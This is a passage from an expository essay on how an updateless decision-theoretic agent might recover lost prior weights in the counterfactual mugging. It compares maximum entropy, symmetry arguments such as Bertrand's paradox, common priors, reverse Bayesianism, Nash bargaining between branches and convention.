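exp(H) is the number of equally likely worlds that would have the same entropy as Q. In the four-world example, where the posterior is (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0), H is about 0.637 and exp(H) is about 1.89. The rule divides the weight as if there were 1.89 surviving worlds and 2 excluded ones, so λ is about 0.486 and the reconstructed prior is about (0.162, 0.324, 0.257, 0.257).

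The agent's actual prior was (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), with a λ of 0.3. Conditioning the reconstruction on E gives the right posterior, as it would for any compatible prior, but the reconstruction overstates the weight of E and makes w₃ and w₄ equally likely. It would have been exact if the agent had started with equal weights on all four worlds, but then w₁ and w₂ would have equal weights in the posterior, and they don't. The agent can therefore tell that it didn't start out indifferent among the four worlds, so it has little reason to suppose that it was indifferent between w₃ and w₄.

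### Counting the excluded worlds

The formula counts worlds, so λ changes if the agent describes the same possibilities in more or less detail.

| Change to the four worlds | exp(H) | m | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | 2 | 0.486 |
| Merge w₃ and w₄ | 1.89 | 1 | 0.654 |
| Split w₄ in two | 1.89 | 3 | 0.386 |
| Split w₁ evenly in two | 2.38 | 2 | 0.543 |
| Split every world evenly in two | 3.78 | 4 | 0.486 |

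Splitting every world evenly in two leaves λ unchanged, because it doubles both exp(H) and m, but splitting only some worlds changes λ, even if the distinction used to split them has nothing to do with E.

*Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, by Halpern and Koller, gives an example that fits the formula exactly. Someone knows only that half of all birds fly, and wants the probability that some object is a bird. Flying and flightless birds are equally likely, so exp(H) is 2. If her language has the words "bird" and "fly", it also divides non-birds into flying and flightless, so m is 2 and the probability is 1/2. If it has "bird" and "flying bird" instead, non-birds form a single case, so m is 1 and the probability is 2/3.

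Irrelevant news can also change the reconstruction. In the mugging with the $150 prize, suppose the agent has learned that the coin landed tails but doesn't know the time of day. Its worlds are heads, tails by day and tails by night.

| Confidence that it is day | Reconstructed weight of heads | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.333 | Refuse |
| 90 percent | 0.419 | Pay |
| 99 percent | 0.486 | Pay |
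| Certain, after looking outside | 0.333 | Refuse |

As the agent's confidence that it is day rises from 50 to 99 percent, the two tails worlds count less and less as separate worlds, so heads gains weight. But when the agent looks outside and becomes certain, tails by night is excluded too. The agent no longer has its old odds between day and night, so the rule gives all three worlds equal weight. An agent that was 99 percent sure of day would therefore switch from paying to refusing after looking outside, although nothing it saw bears on how likely heads was before the toss.

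Philosophers have debated similar behaviour in Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, which Grove and Halpern discuss in *Probability Update* (2013). A soldier on exercises is lost and thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Red headquarters area. Most people think this tells her nothing about whether she is in Red territory. But maximum entropy lowers the probability of Red from 0.5 to about 0.467, by the formula for λ with m = 2. Any other uneven odds would also lower it. Grove and Halpern ask whether she should then become more confident of being in Blue territory before she hears the odds, if she knows only that they will be uneven.

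Their own solution treats the message as a fact about what headquarters believes, and she conditions on that fact in a larger set of possibilities. With some further assumptions, this leaves the probability of Red at one half. One assumption is an even distribution over the beliefs headquarters might hold, and they point out that what counts as even depends on which quantities are used to describe those beliefs.

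Halpern and Koller prove that if the only information is that certain things are true, a rule whose answers never change with the description can do essentially no more than draw logical consequences. In the mugging, logic requires only that heads had a prior weight below 1, so such a rule couldn't settle whether to pay. Halpern and Koller conclude that the choice of language carries information, and that a rule's answers should stay the same only under suitable changes of description.

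One can build such information into the calculation. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) defines entropy relative to a measure M, which specifies how much each world counts. If M gives each half of a split world half of its former weight, the split no longer changes λ. But the agent then needs M, and the result depends on which M it uses. The method returns the agent's old prior, (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), if M is that prior, but returns (0.3, 0.6, 0.05, 0.05), which fits the same posterior, if M is set to those values.

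*Taking risks and picking posteriors* finds a related problem with another way of choosing priors. The method compares how accurate each prior would be in its best case, second-best case and so on down to the worst, with weights that reflect the agent's attitude to risk. If the agent chooses a prior together with a plan for updating it, the permitted priors depend on what evidence it might receive. In one four-world example, two different lists of possible evidence have no permitted prior in common. The post recommends choosing the prior on its own first. An agent that used the combined method to replace a lost prior would have to remember what other evidence it could have received in place of E.

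### Symmetries that single out an answer

The best defence of these methods is that some problems have a symmetry that leaves only one answer. Suppose a glass contains water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2. An even distribution over that ratio gives a probability of 1/3 that there is more wine than water, while an even distribution over the ratio of wine to water gives 2/3. Norton observes that swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns one description of the problem into the other, so anyone who knows nothing else should use the same distribution for both ratios. Neither even distribution meets this condition. The best-known density that does is proportional to 1/x, where x is the ratio, and it gives a probability of 1/2.

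Jaynes used a similar argument for a density that the statistician Harold Jeffreys had proposed for an unknown time t. This density is also proportional to 1/t, and it keeps its form whether one measures t in minutes or seconds. If t could be any positive number, the total weight would be infinite, so the agent would need limits on t before using the density as a prior.

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) applied the method to a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand had published in the 1880s. Someone draws a chord at random across a circle. How likely is it to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The chord is longer if its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. Bertrand gave three answers:

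- If every distance from the centre to the midpoint is equally likely, the probability is 1/2.
- If one end of the chord is fixed and every direction from it is equally likely, the probability is 1/3.
- If the midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere in the circle's area, the probability is 1/4.

Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto the circle. The problem doesn't specify which way an observer faces, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies, so its answer, if it has a definite one, can't depend on any of these. Since the observer's direction doesn't matter, the density of chord midpoints depends only on r, their distance from the centre. Since the circle's size doesn't matter, the density must be proportional to r^(q − 2) for some positive number q, which rules out the distribution behind Bertrand's 1/3. The chance of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. Since the circle's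 exact position doesn't matter, the same density must apply to two slightly displaced circles crossed by the same straws. This is possible only if q is 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The lengths of the chords from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution. Jaynes had expected this because any other distribution would vary from one circle to the next, and someone who can barely hit the circle doesn't have the skill to produce such differences.

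He described the method as indifference between problems rather than between events. On this view, an agent in the mugging should ask which changes to the problem would leave it in the same state of knowledge, rather than list cases and count them. If exchanging the two faces of the coin is such a change, heads and tails each get one half, however finely the agent divides tails according to when Omega visits.

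The exchange also helps if the agent is unsure of the coin's chance of heads, x. An even distribution over x gives heads a probability of 1/2, but an even distribution over the square root of x gives it a probability of 1/3, which is too low for the $150 prize. If the agent's beliefs about x must stay the same when it exchanges heads and tails, the average of x is 1/2 whatever the rest of the distribution.

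### Choosing the symmetry

Critics reply that the agent has to decide which symmetry to apply. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that Jaynes's three conditions can lead to any of Bertrand's answers, depending on how one imagines the chord being chosen. In an experiment, Drory picked a random point on the rim of a circle, stood a thin stick on it and let the stick fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords were long, a proportion of 0.339.

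This agrees with the 1/3 that Drory derives from rotation, scale and position. His conditions have the same names as Jaynes's but differ mathematically. Jaynes compares a large circle with a smaller concentric one. Drory's stick always starts on the rim, so he has to compare circles that touch at that point. He concludes that symmetry is useful for finding a distribution once someone has specified the procedure, but can't replace that specification.

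*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) argues that the puzzle has a unique solution if one states it unambiguously and applies indifference at the level where the randomness occurs. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) finds that indifference requires only rotational symmetry, and proves that this allows any answer from 0 to 1. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel objects that Jaynes answered a narrower question than Bertrand's. He argues that one can't be indifferent over a continuous range of chords without first choosing a way to measure sets of them. He and Rowbottom later showed that maximum entropy doesn't yield a unique answer either.

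Too many symmetries can be as much of a problem as too few. Norton considers someone who knows only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. She could describe it equally well by 1 − x or by 1 − √(2x − x²), and applying either change twice returns the original x. If her beliefs must stay the same under the first change, the weight below 0.5 has to equal the weight above 0.5. If they must also stay the same under the second, the weight below 0.5 has to equal the weight above about 0.134. So there can be no weight between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument from other starting points removes the weight everywhere else, so no probability distribution satisfies both conditions.

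If x is a coin's chance of heads, the agent can reasonably keep the first change and ignore the second, since 1 − x is the chance of tails and the other expression has no obvious meaning. But that decision uses what the agent knows about coins. Jaynes acknowledged that the method depends on prior judgements of relevance. He noted that the statement of Bertrand's problem also leaves out the time of day and the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay, and that requiring the answer not to depend on them helps only someone who already thought they might matter. He also doubted that the method could solve every problem, and suggested that the wine and water puzzle might have so many symmetries that no solution could satisfy them all.

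In the mugging, the agent could treat the two faces of the coin as interchangeable, which gives heads a weight of 1/2. It could instead treat the three cases of heads, tails by day and tails by night as interchangeable, which gives heads 1/3. Choosing between these symmetries already requires a judgement about how much weight heads should have, because the agent has to decide whether the excluded heads world corresponds to everything that could happen on tails or only to one kind of visit.

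Norton responds by giving up the assumption that a probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He proposes that a completely ignorant agent has the same degree of belief in every proposition that is neither certainly true nor certainly false. An agent ignorant about the coin and the time of day would believe "tails" and "tails by day" to the same degree, which probabilities could represent only if "tails by night" had probability zero. Norton's proposal removes the contradictions, but the agent can't multiply such a degree by $150, so it still has no expected values for comparing the two policies.

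The version with two predictors is harder, because the agent has no coin to guide it. Symmetry between Omega and No-mega, who rewards agents that would refuse, suggests equal weights for the two on heads, which makes refusing better at Nesov's stakes. An agent that wants to pay has to deny this symmetry. It can point out that Omega also asks for money on tails, while No-mega has no corresponding role. This difference may be a reason for unequal weights, but it doesn't determine which predictor should have more weight, or how much more.

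## Convention and agreement as a source of the missing weights

Symmetry doesn't settle how an agent should divide the heads side between Omega and No-mega. The agent could instead adopt the weights other people use, or weights it could agree on with them. Economists often assume that everyone in a model starts from the same prior, and they can do this without claiming that anyone ever held it.

### Common priors in economics

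In the 1960s John Harsanyi studied games in which players are unsure about each other's identities or aims. As Huttegger explains, Harsanyi converted these games into ones where chance first assigns each player a *type*, which fixes her private information and her beliefs. The conversion requires the *common prior assumption*, that all the players' beliefs derive from a single prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* connects this to the "Harsanyi doctrine", which holds that people with no information would all assign the same probabilities, so any differences in their probabilities come from differences in information.

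Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are *common knowledge*, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. In 1987 Aumann argued that Bayesian players will reach an equilibrium, where none of them could gain by changing strategy alone. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that this argument depends on the common prior assumption.

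An agent that has lost a weight could use a common prior to recover it. Suppose the agent has seen a coin land tails, while a friend who hasn't heard the result gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the two share a prior and otherwise have the same information, the friend's probability is the agent's missing weight, and the agent can get it by asking.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected that it is unclear what such a prior is. Gul argued that if the model describes only what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, then the earlier stage is meaningless, and so is the claim that the players shared a prior then. The alternative is to take the earlier stage literally. Gul called this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian" and thought that a common prior was problematic under it too.

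Aumann replied in the same issue of *Econometrica* that the assumption expresses the idea that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. This could be true even of people who have always had some information. But it is a claim about what rational people would believe, and someone who thinks rational people can start from different priors will reject it. Gul's objection also matters for an agent that first hears of Omega after the toss. The agent may never have weighed heads against tails, so any prior an economist gives it could be a restatement of its present beliefs.

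### What a common prior needs as input

*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) answers this kind of objection by restating the assumption in terms of people's present beliefs. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a simple test that also starts from posteriors. The test lists, for each person, every posterior she could have, depending on what she learns. As in Huttegger's theorem on sets of posteriors, her possible priors are the weighted averages of the posteriors on her list. A group has a common prior if the same distribution is a weighted average of the posteriors on each member's list.

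For example, suppose Ann learns whether E is true, where E is the proposition that w₁ or w₂ is actual. Ben learns whether the number of the actual world is odd or even.

| Person | What the person learns | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | w₁ or w₂ | (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) |
| Ann | w₃ or w₄ | (0, 0, 3/7, 4/7) |
| Ben | w₁ or w₃ | (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0) |
| Ben | w₂ or w₄ | (0, 1/3, 0, 2/3) |

Ann's two posteriors fit any value of λ, the prior weight of E, but Ben's odds determine λ if the two share a prior. His odds of w₁ to w₃ are 1 to 3. In Ann's possible priors, those worlds have weights λ/3 and 3(1 − λ)/7, which are in that ratio only if λ is 0.3. Ben's odds of w₂ to w₄ give the same value, so the only common prior is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4).

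If Ben instead considered w₁ and w₃ equally likely, his two posteriors would require different values of λ, so he and Ann would have no common prior. Samet proves that two people lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet that both expect to win, whatever they learn. Here, Ben could pay Ann $5 in w₂ or w₃, and Ann could pay Ben $7 in w₁ and $3 in w₄. Ann expects to gain $1 if E is true and about 43 cents if it is false. Ben expects to gain $1 if the number is odd and about 33 cents if it is even.

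Samet's test needs each person's full list of possible posteriors. So does Huttegger's version, although it doesn't require the model to specify what anyone learned. If an agent treated the one posterior it has kept as the whole list, its only possible prior would be that posterior, which gives the excluded worlds no weight. Adding a posterior from another time doesn't help much. Huttegger shows that an agent could be certain of E at one time and certain that E is false at another, and both posteriors could come from one prior by conditioning on different evidence.

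The agent may be able to find the missing weight in its beliefs about other people. *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors* (Hellman, 2010) extends another test of Samet's that uses only present beliefs. The test takes Ann's expectation of Ben's probability, then Ben's expectation of Ann's expectation, and so on. A common prior exists if averages of these repeated expectations always settle on the same value, whichever person the sequence starts with.

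In the example with a common prior, Ben's probability for E is 1/4 or 1/3, depending on what he learned. Ann expects it to be about 0.306 if she has learned that E is true, and would expect about 0.298 if she had learned that E was false. Ben's expectation of Ann's expectation is about 0.2996 or 0.3003. These expectations approach λ, which is 0.3. Ann can do this calculation even though she is certain of E, because she knows that Ben is not certain and knows what he thinks she would believe if E were false. If it were common knowledge that E is true, neither person's beliefs about the other would involve worlds where E is false, and the calculation couldn't recover λ.

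A common prior may also differ from a person's actual prior. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, give an example with five worlds. One player learns whether the actual world is among the first three, and another learns whether it is among the first two. The first player starts with weights of 1/6 on each of the first three worlds and 1/4 on each of the other two. The second player gives every world 1/5. The first player's posteriors are the same as if it had also started with 1/5 on every world, and this even distribution is the players' only common prior. If the first player took the common prior to be its own, it would conclude that it had given the first three worlds a total weight of 3/5, when it had given them 1/2.

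Hellman and Pintér infer that only the posteriors matter for behaviour. That is reasonable for bets made after the news, but not for updateless choice. They then argue that the distributions that should count as a person's priors are the ones that don't expose her to a *money pump*, a series of trades that she accepts but expects to lose on overall.

Suppose Ann used the even prior of 1/4 for each of the four worlds. She would value a ticket that pays her $2 in w₁ and costs her $1 in w₂ at 25 cents, so she would buy it for 20 cents. Once she learned whether E was true, she would value the ticket at zero either way, so she would have paid for something she was sure to consider worthless later. She would avoid this if her prior were any weighted average of her two posteriors. In the mugging, however, the possible posteriors are certainty of heads and certainty of tails, and every prior probability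 of heads is a weighted average of these. An agent that only wants to avoid money pumps can therefore give heads any weight.

### Adopting a prior after the fact

Sometimes an agent has no old weight for a possibility because it had never thought of it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of such a possibility. Their example is a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or dare (keep going).

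Alice plays against a predictor that moves first but foresees how she will respond. A normal predictor dares if it foresees that she would swerve and swerves if she would dare. A crazy predictor always dares. Alice's utility is 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after it dares, and −10 if both dare and crash.

Let p be the prior weight of a crazy predictor. If Alice's policy is to always dare, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her, so the policy is worth −10p. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, both kinds of predictor dare and she gets −1. Swerving is therefore better if p is above 1/10.

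| Weight of a crazy predictor | Value of daring | Value of swerving | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −5 | −1 | Swerve |
| 1/20 | −0.5 | −1 | Dare |

A policy of daring, like a policy of paying Omega, can require an act that leaves the agent worse off. If Alice will dare whatever happens, only a crazy predictor would dare against her, so when she sees the predictor dare, she should expect a crash. She still dares because of what the policy would have gained her against a normal predictor.

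Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and expects the predictor to swerve, but it dares, and she realises that it might be crazy. She can't recover p from her old prior, because that prior didn't include crazy predictors at all, even with a weight of zero.

A *closed-minded* agent would stick to its plan. Macé and colleagues think this is clearly undesirable if the prior left out something important. It may even be impossible if the agent has just discovered a rule that forbids the planned action. An *open-minded* agent adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at the start. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior among those consistent with its past actions.

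Macé and colleagues don't specify which prior the agent should have had. The principle of indifference would give each kind of predictor a weight of 1/2, so Alice would swerve. She could also think about how predictors come to exist, perhaps through an evolutionary process, and estimate how many are crazy. If she concluded that one in twenty was crazy, she would dare. Macé and colleagues also want to allow for agents discovering better principles for setting priors, so Alice's answer might change again after more reflection.

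An opponent can exploit this openness. Suppose Alice would give crazy predictors a weight of 1/2 if she thought of them. A normal predictor that foresees this can dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors, which leads her to swerve. She then gets −1. If she had been sure to dare, the normal predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Alice could protect herself by refusing to revise her plan whenever doing so would let someone exploit her. In this game she would then always dare, but under her new prior that policy is worth −5, compared with −1 for swerving. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best under its new prior. They prefer to follow the new prior.

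Opponents have a similar opportunity in the mugging. An agent that has thought only of Omega is ready to pay. If someone then mentions No-mega, the agent decides that it should have given the two predictors equal weight, which makes refusing better. An opponent who wants the agent to refuse therefore only has to mention No-mega, without giving any evidence that it exists.

### Keeping the old ratios

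Alice might at least try to keep her opinions about the possibilities she already knew. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, called *reverse Bayesianism*. Under this rule, an agent that becomes aware of new possibilities without learning anything else should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) gives the example of someone drawing balls from an urn who thinks red is twice as likely as blue. If she discovers there are green balls too, red should stay twice as likely as blue, but the rule doesn't determine how likely green should be.

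If an agent's old weights were Q and it becomes aware of additional worlds, its new weights must have the form λQ + (1 − λ)R, where R covers only the additional worlds. This is also the formula for the priors compatible with a posterior, and λ and R are again unknown. But an agent that has conditioned had a particular λ and R beforehand, while an agent that has just become aware of the worlds never did. In the game of Chicken, Alice had thought of only one kind of predictor, so there are no old ratios to preserve. Reverse Bayesianism therefore allows any value of p and doesn't determine whether she should swerve.

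Critics doubt that an agent should always keep even the old ratios. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew describes a counterexample by Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob and hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or his landlord. Bob is a tenant, so you also give a probability of 1/2 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that Bob may share the flat with another tenant. If you keep the ratio between "Bob" and "a tenant", they remain equally probable, which leaves no probability that the other tenant is singing.

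Applying the rule only to the most specific old possibilities, Bob and the landlord, avoids this result, because their odds can stay even while the other tenant takes some probability from both. Pettigrew has a counterexample to this version too. Suppose you give equal probabilities to your friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Then you learn there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have if you had known of them all from the start. But the odds of liberal to conservative then rise from even to 2 to 1.

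A defender could answer that the two kinds of liberal are subcategories, so they should share the one-third probability that liberals already had. Pettigrew replies that a classification of political views may not tell you how common each view is. He concludes that rationality constrains the response to new awareness much less than the response to new evidence. He notes that philosophers who think each body of evidence justifies only one set of probabilities don't need the old ratios, because they can work out the new probabilities directly.

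Macé and colleagues report a broader objection, from Mahtani and from Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, that becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose the commuter sees her neighbour cross the street to avoid her, and thinks he is three times as likely to be angry with her as to be still friendly. Then she realises that he might be hiding a birthday present. She now has a better explanation of why a friendly neighbour would avoid her, so the odds that he is angry should fall, although she has observed nothing new.

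Schipper asks why an agent should trust its old ratios at all if it formed them using an incomplete list of possibilities. He also shows that slight doubt about the prior can be enough to change them. In a version of his example, an agent is 90 percent confident in a prior that gives two propositions even odds, and 10 percent confident in one that gives them odds of 2 to 1. It uses whichever prior it is most confident in, so it starts with even odds. It then becomes aware of a new distinction. Of the many ways to extend the even prior, the agent considers ten and divides its 90 percent equally among them, giving each 9 percent. It considers only one extension of the other prior, which keeps the whole 10 percent. The agent now uses that extension, so its odds change to 2 to 1, even though every extension preserved the ratios of its original prior.

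An agent that wants to recover an old prior may test a proposed prior against the ratios between the surviving worlds' weights. This test assumes that only conditioning has changed the agent's weights. If the agent has become aware of new possibilities since it formed the prior, that may also have changed the ratios, and the test could reject the right prior.

### Bargaining between branches

Another proposal treats an updateless policy as a bargain between the branches of a possible history, or between the hypotheses in a prior. In *Nash bargaining*, the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains relative to having no agreement. The bargain determines how much each branch counts, so a branch in which a fair coin landed heads need not get a weight of one half.

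Suppose an agent has $500 and Omega can visit it five times over the same coin toss, with Nesov's stakes each time. Suppose also that both branches would end up with nothing if they failed to agree.

| Number of payments | Money on tails | Money on heads | Product, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.2 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.1 |
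| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The product is largest with two payments, so the agent pays twice and then refuses. An agent that gave each side a weight of one half and maximised expected money would instead pay all five times. If Omega accepted payments of any size, with prizes in proportion, the product would be largest at a total payment of $247.50. An agent that maximised expected money would accept an intermediate amount like this only if it gave heads a weight of exactly 1/101, which makes paying and refusing equally good.

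An acknowledged difficulty with the proposal is that the tails branch in a counterfactual mugging pays and gets nothing back, since the heads branch has nothing to offer it. The example above avoids this only by assuming that the tails branch would lose its $500 without an agreement. If it could refuse and keep the money, any payment would leave it worse off, so it would never agree to pay.

Supporters hope paying Omega could be part of a larger bargain in which the tails branch gains elsewhere. For example, both branches have a reason to agree in the version where Omega asks for money however the coin lands. But an agent facing a single mugging would have to know which other deals connect its branches and how much each branch could gain from them.

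The result also depends on how one counts the parties. If tails by day and tails by night bargain as separate branches, each with $500, the total payment falls from $247.50 to about $163. An agent that uses bargaining to replace its lost weights must therefore decide how to divide the possibilities, as it would under the principle of indifference.

### Choosing a convention and keeping to it

Agents could also adopt weights by convention. Hédoin connects the common prior assumption with Herbert Gintis's theory of social norms, in which shared norms could give people common priors. A familiar example of a convention is which side of the road to drive on. Either side works, and a driver has good reason to follow the local rule because other drivers do.

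Several conventions might also be equally good for the two predictors. One group of agents could give Omega and No-mega equal weights, and another could ignore any predictor that nobody has met. After Omega asks for money, the first group refuses and the second pays. Both conventions fit the agents' posteriors, and agents could follow either consistently. But an agent facing Omega doesn't gain by using the same weights as its neighbours, because what it receives depends on its own policy, not on theirs.

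In a game of Chicken between two ordinary drivers, a shared convention can be useful even to the driver it disadvantages. If the custom is that northbound drivers swerve, a northbound driver would prefer the opposite custom, but she still does better by swerving because she expects the other driver to keep going. She can work this out from her present beliefs, without needing the weight of any excluded world. By contrast, an agent that has seen tails loses $100 by following a convention of paying Omega, and nobody in the actual world will treat it any better for paying.

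A group could change this by sharing the prizes. Suppose a hundred people each face Omega with a separate coin, and about half get tails. If everyone is disposed to pay, those who get heads receive about $500,000 in total and could reimburse the $5,000 paid by those who get tails. Anyone who got tails and trusted the agreement would then lose nothing by paying, and would gain if the winners also gave her a share. Again she could decide using her posterior alone. In the original mugging there is only one coin, so if it lands tails, nobody has a prize to share.

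An agent that chooses a convention after the toss can also pick one that suits it. With the $150 prize, for example, an agent that wants to keep its $100 could count tails by day and tails by night as separate cases, which favours refusing. It could prevent this by choosing its convention before any toss and recording the choice. If its prior followed that convention, it could then recover its old weights from the record.
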